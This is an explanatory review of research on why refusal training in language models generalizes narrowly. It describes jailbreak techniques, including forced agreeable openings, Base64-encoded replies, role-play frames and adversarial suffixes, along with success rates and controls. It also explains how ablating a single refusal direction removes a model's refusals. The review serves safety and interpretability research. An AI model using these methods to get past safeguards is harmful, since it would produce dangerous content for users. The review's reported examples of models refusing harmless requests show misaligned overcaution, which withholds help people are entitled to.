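# Why refusal training generalizes narrowly: what the evidence from inside language models shows

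## What does the behavioral account claim, and what does it predict inside a model?

Refusal training teaches a language model, by examples or by reward, to decline harmful requests. It works well on requests that state the harm plainly, but much less well when someone rewords the same request, translates it or puts it into an unusual format. Such a change is called a jailbreak if it gets a safety-trained model to comply. Most researchers start from a behavioral explanation that dates from 2023 and is based on what models answer and on public accounts of their training. Since then, researchers have measured what happens inside models with public weights when they refuse harmful requests and when they comply. The original statement of the behavioral account does not spell out what to expect inside a model, so one has to work that out before comparing the account with these measurements.

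### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces a reply one token at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer requests instead of continuing them, and refusal training teaches it which requests to refuse. Developers often combine these last two stages.

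Most companies publish little about this process, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly all of it for one model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages on selected text followed. Then came supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates example replies), preference tuning (it learns to favor the better of two replies) and reinforcement learning (rewards make high-scoring replies more likely). For the larger model, the first three stages took about 47 days and the rest took about nine.

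Safety examples make up a small part of those nine days. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, or about half a percent. Yet the model's behavior changes a lot. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo model gave unsafe answers in 39.0% of cases before any fine-tuning, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning of the chat version, and 3.9% in the finished chat version. Nearly all of the drop came in one short stage that used a small fraction of the text the model had seen by then, though these checkpoints do not separate the effect of the safety examples from that of the other fine-tuning data.

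Refusal training teaches a model to make a yes-or-no decision about the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe it this way in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), and they call the result brittle. They gave o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material. It refused the one whose wording hinted at harm and fully answered the one in neutral engineering language. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that scores the safety of the reply rather than the apparent intent of the request.

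### The two failure modes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

Wei and colleagues called the first failure mode competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text fluently, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can put safety in conflict with the other two. In their running example, a user asks which tools will cut down a stop sign. Suppose the user also tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model has reason to comply, because instruction tuning penalized it for ignoring harmless instructions and this one looks harmless. After that opening, a refusal would be a very odd continuation compared with the pretraining text. Two of the three training goals now favor an answer, and the model gives one despite its safety training.

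In the second mode, mismatched generalization, the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover, because pretraining data is far larger and more varied than safety data. An example is the same stop-sign question written in Base64, a standard scheme for encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learned Base64 from pretraining text and can follow instructions written in it, but their safety data probably included few or no refusal examples in Base64. Wei and colleagues couldn't confirm this because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its safety data.

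The idea covers more than codes and ciphers. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, tested 13 models on 1,442 malicious queries. Most of the models did worse when they had to pick the safer of two answers, or judge whether an answer was safe, than when they replied to the query directly. Mou and colleagues attribute this to safety training designed for open-ended replies. Choosing badly in a multiple-choice test is a different failure from answering a harmful request, but the proposed explanation is similar in both cases. The training covered one kind of task, and what the models learned didn't carry over to others.

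Wei and colleagues also claimed that scale alone will remove neither mode, and they argued this differently for each. In the case of competing objectives they pointed to the quantity that training maximizes. The recipe behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from which GPT-4's training descends, has roughly this shape:

reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

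Here β and γ weight the second and third terms. A reply that earns a high safety reward can still have a lower total because of the other two terms, so a trade-off exists even during safety training. It remains in a bigger model, which maximizes the same sum. With mismatched generalization, scale may make the problem worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability that a larger model gains. They concluded that safety mechanisms would need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

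### What the 2023 study tested

Wei and colleagues queried GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in the spring of 2023, so their study does not show how well current systems hold up. They used 32 curated requests, half from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's adversarial testing, and 317 requests generated by GPT-4. They did not look at the generated requests until they had collected the data, and they dropped any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without an attack. They then labeled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

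Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the requests evaluated and on all 32 curated ones. These figures count a request as broken if any attack tried on it worked, and a few of the attacks came from a public website rather than from the two principles. The best single attack on GPT-4, which combined several techniques, got it to answer 94% of the curated requests. The best single attack on Claude v1.3 got answers to 84%.

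High success rates show that the attacks work, but the controls are better evidence of why, because they keep the form of an attack and change only the part that is supposed to make it work. The table uses Wei and colleagues' results to show the share of the 32 curated requests that each model answered.

| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 3% | 0% |
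| Request prescribes an agreeable opening | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Control: request prescribes a neutral greeting | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Request sets rules against refusal wording | 25% | 28% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 3% | 38% |
| Control: only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Control: only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 0% | 3% |

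For GPT-4, 22% against 6% means seven requests against two, a difference too small to rely on alone. The inverted rules are better evidence. They look just as odd as the original rules, yet the number of answered requests falls from eight to none. If any strange-looking prompt could escape safety training, the inverted rules should have worked on at least some requests. The content of the instructions evidently matters, as the competing objectives explanation predicts.

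Two other results are relevant to narrow generalization. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. Three of the four role-play attacks from the public website never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of the requests. Under two of these attacks, the model also failed to answer a harmless control question whose answer was "unicorn". The training may have taught it to refuse prompts that looked like role-play attacks, whatever the request inside them. Other kinds of attack still worked, and for each curated request, at least one attack worked.

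There is less evidence on scale. In the full Base64 condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the requests because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 answered a third of them, and it was vulnerable to the attack because it could follow the encoding. But role-play attacks worked better on the smaller model, and the two models had also received different amounts of safety training. A comparison of two models from one company cannot show how safety changes with size. The study supports the weaker claim that a more capable model can be open to attacks that a less capable one is immune to.

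### Why behavior cannot separate the two modes

In both modes, the observable result is that the model answers. To assign an attack to one mode or the other, a researcher has to infer from the prompt's wording how it likely relates to the training data, and that reasoning often supports either label. For example, Wei and colleagues list restrictions on writing style under competing objectives and unusual output formats, such as JSON, under mismatched generalization. Their attack that asks for a reply in JSON could fit either category.

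Base64 is not a clean example of mismatched generalization, because refusal mostly did extend to Base64 requests. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude v1.3 refused 97% of the time. Both models could read the encoding, since both answered the harmless control question in that condition. The attack became strong only when the reply also had to be in Base64. In one refusal that Wei and colleagues print, GPT-4 first writes out the decoded request in plain English and then declines it, and a Base64 reply leaves no room for that step. Wei and colleagues themselves connect this to attacks that prescribe an agreeable opening, which also work because the opening of a reply steers what follows. Their best example of mismatched generalization therefore depends partly on the mechanism behind their other failure mode.

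Later classifications have not removed the difficulty. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) kept the two modes and added a third for lack of robustness, plus a class of "mixed attacks" that combine techniques. They define lack of robustness as harmful areas with too few training examples, which is hard to tell apart from mismatched generalization. They also write that the reasons safeguards fail "remain insufficiently understood". *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the two original labels.

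Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses because they worked with closed commercial models. They suggested interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as a way to investigate further.

### Reading a model from the inside

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, or activations, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. A layer has two parts: an attention module, whose parallel "heads" combine information across tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, 2026). The heads' outputs sum linearly into the stream (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak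 Attacks*, 2026). Components could therefore be "competing" in a literal sense, since one can push the stream toward a refusal while another pushes it the opposite way.

Chat-template tokens are fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. At the last of these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. If the model is about to refuse, some sign of the refusal should be present at that token.

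Researchers often look for such signs as directions in a model's activations. For example, they can average the activations for many French sentences, do the same for many English ones, and subtract the English average from the French one. The result is a direction along which the two languages differ, and how far a new sentence's activations extend along it gives a single number for how "French" they are. The same subtraction works for harmful and harmless requests, or for requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. The second contrast gives the refusal direction. Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to test whether they contain some piece of information.

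These results are correlational. A probe may be able to read harmfulness from the activations even if the model doesn't use that information when it replies, and the probe may not be detecting harmfulness at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, and that a method based on short word sequences did about as well. A probe can therefore fail on an unfamiliar attack even when the model's own representation of harm is intact, and it can succeed without detecting harm.

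Interventions give stronger evidence because researchers change the activations and check whether the behavior changes too. In ablation, the most common form, they remove a component or a direction and see what the model then does. For example, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) switched off individual attention heads and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. It classed heads as safety heads if removing them raised the rate and as continuation heads if removing them lowered it. An intervention shows that a component can affect the behavior in the setting tested. It may also damage the model in other ways, so careful researchers check that the replies remain coherent and that the model still answers harmless requests.

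### What each failure mode should look like inside

The 2023 account by Wei and colleagues does not mention activations. An objective is something that developers optimize during training. It shapes the model's weights, but the finished model does not contain it as such. "Generalization" in the account refers to the relation between training data and new inputs. Turning either term into a claim about the residual stream is a reasonable inference, but they did not make it, and internal evidence against it would not by itself refute what they said about training.

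Two terms make the inference easier to state. A recognition failure occurs when the model complies because it does not represent the request as harmful. A trigger failure occurs when the model does represent the request as harmful, but too little refusal signal follows to produce a refusal. The closest published parallel is in Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a study of jailbreaks across languages that sorts failures into upstream ones (the representation of harm is too weak), downstream ones (the harm is represented and the refusal signal is not strong enough) and mixed ones. Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold decision, in which the model refuses a request x when

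r · h(x) > τ

where h(x) is the activation vector at the last template token, r is the refusal direction and τ is a cut-off. A trigger failure is then a request with a clear harm signal whose projection onto r stays below τ.

Chowdhury and colleagues show how one might measure the two separately. They compute the average difference between harmful requests and matched harmless ones, first for plain requests (call it r̄) and then for the same requests inside a role-play frame (call it δ). Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the division stable, their score is

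ρ = ⟨δ, r̄⟩ / ‖r̄‖²

A score near one means the harmful–harmless difference has kept its strength inside the frame, and a score near zero means it has mostly disappeared. The score is measured twice, over the tokens of the request and over the template tokens just before the reply. A low score at the request would point to a recognition failure. A high score at the request but a low one before the reply would point to a trigger failure.

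Competing objectives should show up as trigger failure. The stop-sign question with its prescribed opening is in ordinary English, well within what refusal training covered, so the model should register the harm as usual but still fail to refuse. The added instruction might weaken the refusal signal itself, or the signal might form at full strength while a stronger influence toward answering overrides it. Only the second is competition in the strict sense. To establish it, researchers would have to find that opposing influence and show that removing it restores the refusal.

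Mismatched generalization makes a less definite prediction, because it could cause either of two failures. One is a recognition failure, in which the model understands an unfamiliar input well enough to answer it but does not represent the request as harmful. Most people probably have this reading in mind. It applies only to requests the model can understand. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports, in an analysis it labels exploratory, that the harm signal collapses under encodings that the tested models could not decode. That collapse does not support the account, because the models had no ability on those inputs for safety to lag behind. Mismatched generalization could also cause a trigger failure, in which the model recognizes the harm but does not connect it with refusal. This could happen if the model learned to represent harm from the whole breadth of pretraining but learned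 to connect harm with refusal only from a narrow set of fine-tuning examples.

The two modes therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the two internal failures. Recognition failure on a request that the model can evidently read fits mismatched generalization and gives little support to competing objectives, although a fictional frame might conceivably blur the representation of harm too. Trigger failure fits both modes, so one has to look at the prompt to tell them apart. A plain translation into a language that safety training barely covered contains no instruction that conflicts with refusing. If the harm signal is present and the model still does not refuse, a weak connection between that signal and refusal is the better explanation. If the model fails to refuse in plain English, but refuses once an intervention cancels the internal effect of the added instruction, competition is the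 better explanation.

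## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

The threshold rule r · h(x) > τ reduces refusal to one number. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, provided the main evidence that this rule approximately describes real models. They first traced which neurons and attention heads contribute to a refusal, but found only a rough outline of a circuit. They then considered the hypothesis that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and inserting it should cause them.

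### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues worked with 13 open chat models that have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model and recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens. For every layer and each of these token positions, they computed the difference in means:

r = (mean of h(x) over harmful requests) − (mean of h(x) over harmless requests)

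This gives many candidate vectors per model. They kept one, which they chose on a separate set of requests, mainly by how well removing it stopped refusals. To find out how strongly a new request expresses the direction, one scales r to length one and projects the request's activations onto it:

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

projection of x = r̂ · h(x)

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but an invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (1, 1) on harmless requests and (4, 5) on harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless mean projects to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the harmful mean projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Assume the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds the midpoint, 3.9.

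A request at (4, 1) has the same first coordinate as the harmful mean, but it projects to only 3.2, so the toy model answers it. If the first coordinate represented the request's topic, for example, the model would have detected a dangerous topic as strongly as it does in the average harmful request and still not refused.

The toy numbers also show why the two causal tests make sense. Subtracting each mean's component along the direction moves both means to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). Adding five units of the direction to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean.

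The method has a built-in ambiguity. It contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and since chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, this is almost the same as contrasting refused requests with answered ones. The resulting vector could therefore reflect the harm, the decision to refuse or some mixture. Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what it represents and called it the refusal direction for convenience. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) later identified a distinct harmfulness direction, whose average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

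### Removing and adding the direction

For the removal test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set that covers ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. They checked each reply for stock refusal phrases and used a separate model to judge whether it was safe. When they ablated the direction, refusal rates fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers.

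For the addition test, the researchers took 128 harmless requests and raised the activations along the direction to the level typical of harmful requests, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. This test is more independent than the removal test, because the researchers had chosen the direction mainly for its effect when removed.

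They also showed that a permanent change to a model's weights can have the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs.

Removing the direction generally had little effect on benchmarks of the models' other abilities, except for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

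Removing the refusal direction also affects other abilities more in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the direction in Olmo 3 7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's accuracy at judging whether actions are right or wrong barely changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of ablation lowered that accuracy from 75% to about 60%. Removing random directions left it at about 75%, so the drop was specific to the refusal direction.

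There is strong causal evidence that one vector per model controls refusal of plainly harmful requests, across several model families and a wide range of sizes. This evidence doesn't rule out other vectors that could also control refusal.

### Cones and independent directions

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by averaging. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for vectors with two properties: adding more of the vector steadily raises the probability of refusal, and removing it stops refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

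They then asked whether whole regions of activation space meet these requirements. A concept cone is the set of all directions that one can build from a few basis vectors at right angles to each other, using only non-negative weights:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero

In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a cone that fills the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models. One plausible reason is that larger models have a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, against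 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), with room for more separate directions.

Orthogonal directions can still affect each other inside a network. Removing a direction v from one layer's activations doesn't change their projection onto an orthogonal direction r at that layer. But later layers compute their output from the altered activations, and that output may contain less of r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

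They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change how strongly the other appears at any of the layers examined. Even under this constraint, they found several further directions whose removal reduced refusals much more than removing random vectors did, though each new direction had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together reduced refusals more than removing one. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not, presumably because those directions, unlike the independent ones, are copies of one mechanism.

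This evidence has two limits. First, Wollschläger and colleagues aimed every search at the same target replies, which they had generated with the help of the original difference-in-means direction. Second, such searches find vectors that change refusal when researchers manipulate them, whether or not the model relies on those vectors in ordinary use. To address the second limit, they showed that an adversarial suffix could weaken one of the independent directions, and that such suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but they had optimized the suffixes to do so, and ordinary harmful requests may affect it very little.

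### Different directions for different refusals

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy. The other five cover requests that exceed the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a human, incomplete questions, unanswerable questions, and harmless requests that look dangerous.

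In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal. The directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions are distinct. They still have a lot in common, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost orthogonal (Reblitz-Richardson puts the chance value at 0.012 for Olmo 3). Some of the similarity comes from the method, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same harmless average.

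Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Nearly every direction made the model refuse almost everything, harmful or not. They describe this as a single control knob. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Directions from safety requests, for example, produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

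This result is weaker evidence for a common effect than it appears, because differences between directions are hard to see at strengths where models refuse nearly every request. The direction for incomplete questions was also an exception. It left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%, which was already the baseline for the test set.

Removing the directions separated the categories more clearly. For some of Joad and colleagues' directions, the table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing once they removed the direction.

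| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the non-safety categories. The figures for general safety requests do not fit well with this result, so the exact size of the single-category effects is uncertain. In all three models, however, the mixed direction had a much larger effect than any single-category direction.

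A little algebra helps to explain why. If the harmful requests come from several categories, their overall mean is a weighted average of the category means. Subtract the same harmless mean throughout, and the overall direction becomes the same weighted average of the category directions:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here each w is a category's share of the requests. Averaging keeps what the category directions have in common and cancels much of what is specific to each. In an idealized case where 11 directions of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.74 with each, so it is closer to every category than the categories are to each other. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from three combined datasets, so their single direction was already an average of this sort, though over a narrower range of refusals.

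Joad and colleagues also looked for the common part directly, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret. Some refusal features recurred across the categories, but more appeared in only one or a few. These rarer features were associated with a particular subject or style, such as legal disclaimers. The specific features can affect whether a model refuses as well as how it words the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, ablating features aligned with one category's direction selectively reduced refusals in that category.

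### How one direction can suffice when several exist

Arditi et al. showed that a change along one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. Wollschläger et al. and Joad et al. showed that this direction is not unique. The two claims are compatible, and the invented two-dimensional model illustrates why.

The toy model refuses if 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second exceeds 3.9. At the harmless mean, (1, 1), this sum is 1.4. Moving 2.5 units from there along the refusal direction brings the sum to the threshold, as does moving about 4.2 units along the first axis or about 3.1 units along the second. The axes are at right angles, and every direction between them also works. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, even though a single weighted sum determines whether it refuses.

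Removing directions has less even effects. Setting the second coordinate of the harmful mean to zero lowers the projection from 6.4 to 2.4, so the model answers. Setting the first coordinate to zero instead lowers it to 4.0, just enough for a refusal. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which nearly every direction could cause refusals but removing different directions had very unequal effects.

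The two coordinates are strictly independent, since changing one leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the projection more than removing either one. Independent directions with cumulative effects could therefore be separate inputs to one decision, although Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence does show that the difference-in-means direction doesn't fully account for refusal, because they could weaken refusal while barely changing how strongly that direction appeared. It is still unknown whether the additional contributions combine in a later layer, before the model chooses its first word.

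In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it, so that using fewer gives weaker control and using more brings little improvement. They tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with one, two, three and five dimensions. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models, and it did not have to be a particular one. Three different ways of extracting it all worked on Qwen, and two of the three worked on Llama.

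Even five dimensions did not reliably control refusals when an instruction told the models to decline every request, including harmless ones. Part of the difference from safety refusals may be due to method, because Wang, Miehling and colleagues took the directions for instructed refusals from completed replies but the safety directions from requests alone. However, removing the safety directions also did little to stop instructed refusals, and that result does not depend on how well they extracted the directions for instructed refusals. A model can evidently produce similar refusal wording without relying much on the direction Arditi and colleagues found.

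Changing a single direction is generally enough to control safety refusals, but that direction doesn't account for everything in the model that contributes to refusing.

### Does a single direction explain narrow refusal?

A single refusal direction does not explain why refusal training generalizes narrowly. Under the threshold rule, the model refuses a request x when h(x), which is everything the model computes from the request, has a large enough component along the direction r. Having only one direction does not limit how many requests can meet this condition.

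If a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction would disable refusal, which is a real weakness. But how broadly refusal generalizes depends on which inputs activate the direction. If every kind of harmful request, in every language and format, activated it, refusal would generalize very broadly.

For ordinary requests, a single direction seems to control refusal across many kinds of harm. A direction computed from 128 harmful examples controlled refusals in all ten categories of JailbreakBench, which fits the original hypothesis that many different harmful instructions converge on one feature. Arditi and colleagues could not explain how the model computes that feature from harmful text. If refusal generalizes narrowly, the cause probably lies in that earlier step.

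Reblitz-Richardson studied this earlier step and also distinguishes how easily one can remove refusal from what the decision is based on. He took matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgments, copied part of the activations from one request into the other, and measured how much the refusal signal and a separate moral-judgment signal changed. He copied only the part along directions that carry moral content, increasing the number of directions from one to 16. In Olmo 3, using all 16 reproduced 66% of the full effect on the judgment signal, but only 24% of the effect on the refusal signal. The refusal figure had stopped rising at three directions. A single harm direction reproduced slightly more of the refusal effect, 33%. Refusal in Olmo 3 appears to depend on a narrow harm cue and to make little use of the other moral content the model represents.

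In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent figures were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal, which suggests that its refusal draws on a broad range of moral content. The models' behavior is consistent with this: Llama refused nine of ten harmful requests, while Olmo refused only about 17% of those in the most severe group. Yet a single direction is enough to control refusal in both models. Reblitz-Richardson stopped Olmo's refusals by removing one direction, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that one dimension was also enough for Llama. Because the two models still differ so much, low dimensionality alone probably doesn't make refusal narrow.

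This comparison between models is suggestive at best. The Olmo result is based on 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for one comparison of the two signals includes zero. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and much else. It remained unclear what fed the refusal signal in a third model, Qwen2.5 7B.

Low dimension could still make jailbreaks easier in another way. If refusal depends on one number, an attack only has to lower that number, whereas it would have to defeat every safeguard in a model with several that could each produce a refusal alone. The extra directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found do not seem to be backups of this kind, since removing the original direction usually stops a refusal. The lack of backups helps explain why a jailbreak works once it has lowered the refusal signal, but not why a translation or an unusual format would lower the signal in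 the first place.

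## Does a model still recognize harm when it complies?

A successful jailbreak may be a recognition failure, in which the model does not represent the request as harmful, or a trigger failure, in which it does but still complies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested for this difference in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found that trigger failures are common. How often they occur varies with the attack and the model, and any estimate depends on how far one trusts the measurement.

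### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the chat-template tokens that normally follow the request. On AdvBench, a public set of plainly harmful requests, refusal rates fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The template tokens are the same for every request and add no information about harm, yet refusal evidently depends on them. However, deleting them also puts the prompt into a format that chat training didn't cover, which alone might weaken refusal.

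The researchers then compared activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last template token. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so comparing the two kinds of request mixes harm with refusal. To separate them, the researchers looked at harmful requests that models answer without any attack and harmless requests that they refuse. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", an ordinary trading strategy.

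For each token position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one center and those of answered harmless requests to get another. They then checked which center was closer to the activations of harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the request, activations clustered mainly by harmfulness, with answered harmful requests mostly closer to the harmful center and refused harmless requests mostly closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the chat template, which follows the request, the pattern reversed and activations clustered mainly by refusal.

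The comparison between positions is imperfect because the answered harmful requests at each may differ in kind. In the normal format, the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues had to add requests from SORRY-Bench to find harmful ones that the models answered. Answered harmful requests were easier to find once the researchers had removed the template tokens. For Llama 2, they also plotted both signals for each request in one sample. Many answered harmful requests still resembled the harmful center at the first position, which supports the same conclusion without this problem.

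Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the role of the template tokens without deleting them. They tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. On harmful requests, many attention heads at the last template token shifted their attention from the request to the other template tokens. To test whether this matters, the researchers replaced the information that heads read from the template during a harmful request with the information from the paired harmless request. Doing this for a few heads moved the model much closer to complying. Replacing the information that heads read from the request itself had much less effect in most of the models.

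Leong and colleagues call this template-anchored safety alignment. The decision to refuse depends mostly on information from the request that is already stored at the template tokens, and much less on the request tokens directly. When they made the replacement in the template region throughout the reply, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as under three published attacks, or more often, even though the wording of the request hadn't changed.

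A model can recognize harm without refusing, perhaps partly because few dimensions are active at the template token where the decision forms. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that 8 to 15 dimensions carry most of the variation there in four models. In the three models he compared, the estimate was above 33 for tokens within the text in the same layers. Much of what the model represents about a request may therefore never reach the template token.

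### The reply inversion test

Clustering is only correlational, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations. They computed the harmfulness direction by subtracting the harmless center from the harmful center at the last token of the request, and computed the refusal direction the same way at the last template token. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests can make a model refuse them. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests with the harmfulness direction added, depending on the layer, and up to 100% with the refusal direction added.

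That result can't show that the two directions do different things. A model should refuse if it has come to represent a harmless request as harmful, but it should also refuse if something has pushed it straight toward refusing. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion test so that these two changes would lead to opposite answers:

1. They take a request and append a question about whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.
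2. With no intervention, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
3. They add or subtract one of the directions and check whether the answer changes.

Refusals typically begin with "No", but in this test "No" means the request is harmless. A stronger harm signal should therefore push the model toward "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should push it toward "No". The table compares these predictions with the results for Qwen2.

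| Request and change | Expected if the direction carries harm | Expected if it carries refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless, add refusal direction | Certainly | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless, subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Tends toward "Certainly" |
| Harmful, subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | Shifts to "No" |
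| Harmful, subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Stays "Certainly" |

The second and fifth rows are weak evidence by themselves, since an intervention that did nothing would give the same results. The third row is more informative because subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tends to switch the answer from "No" to "Certainly", when it should stay at "No" if that direction represented harm. Both directions therefore affect the answer, but in opposite ways.

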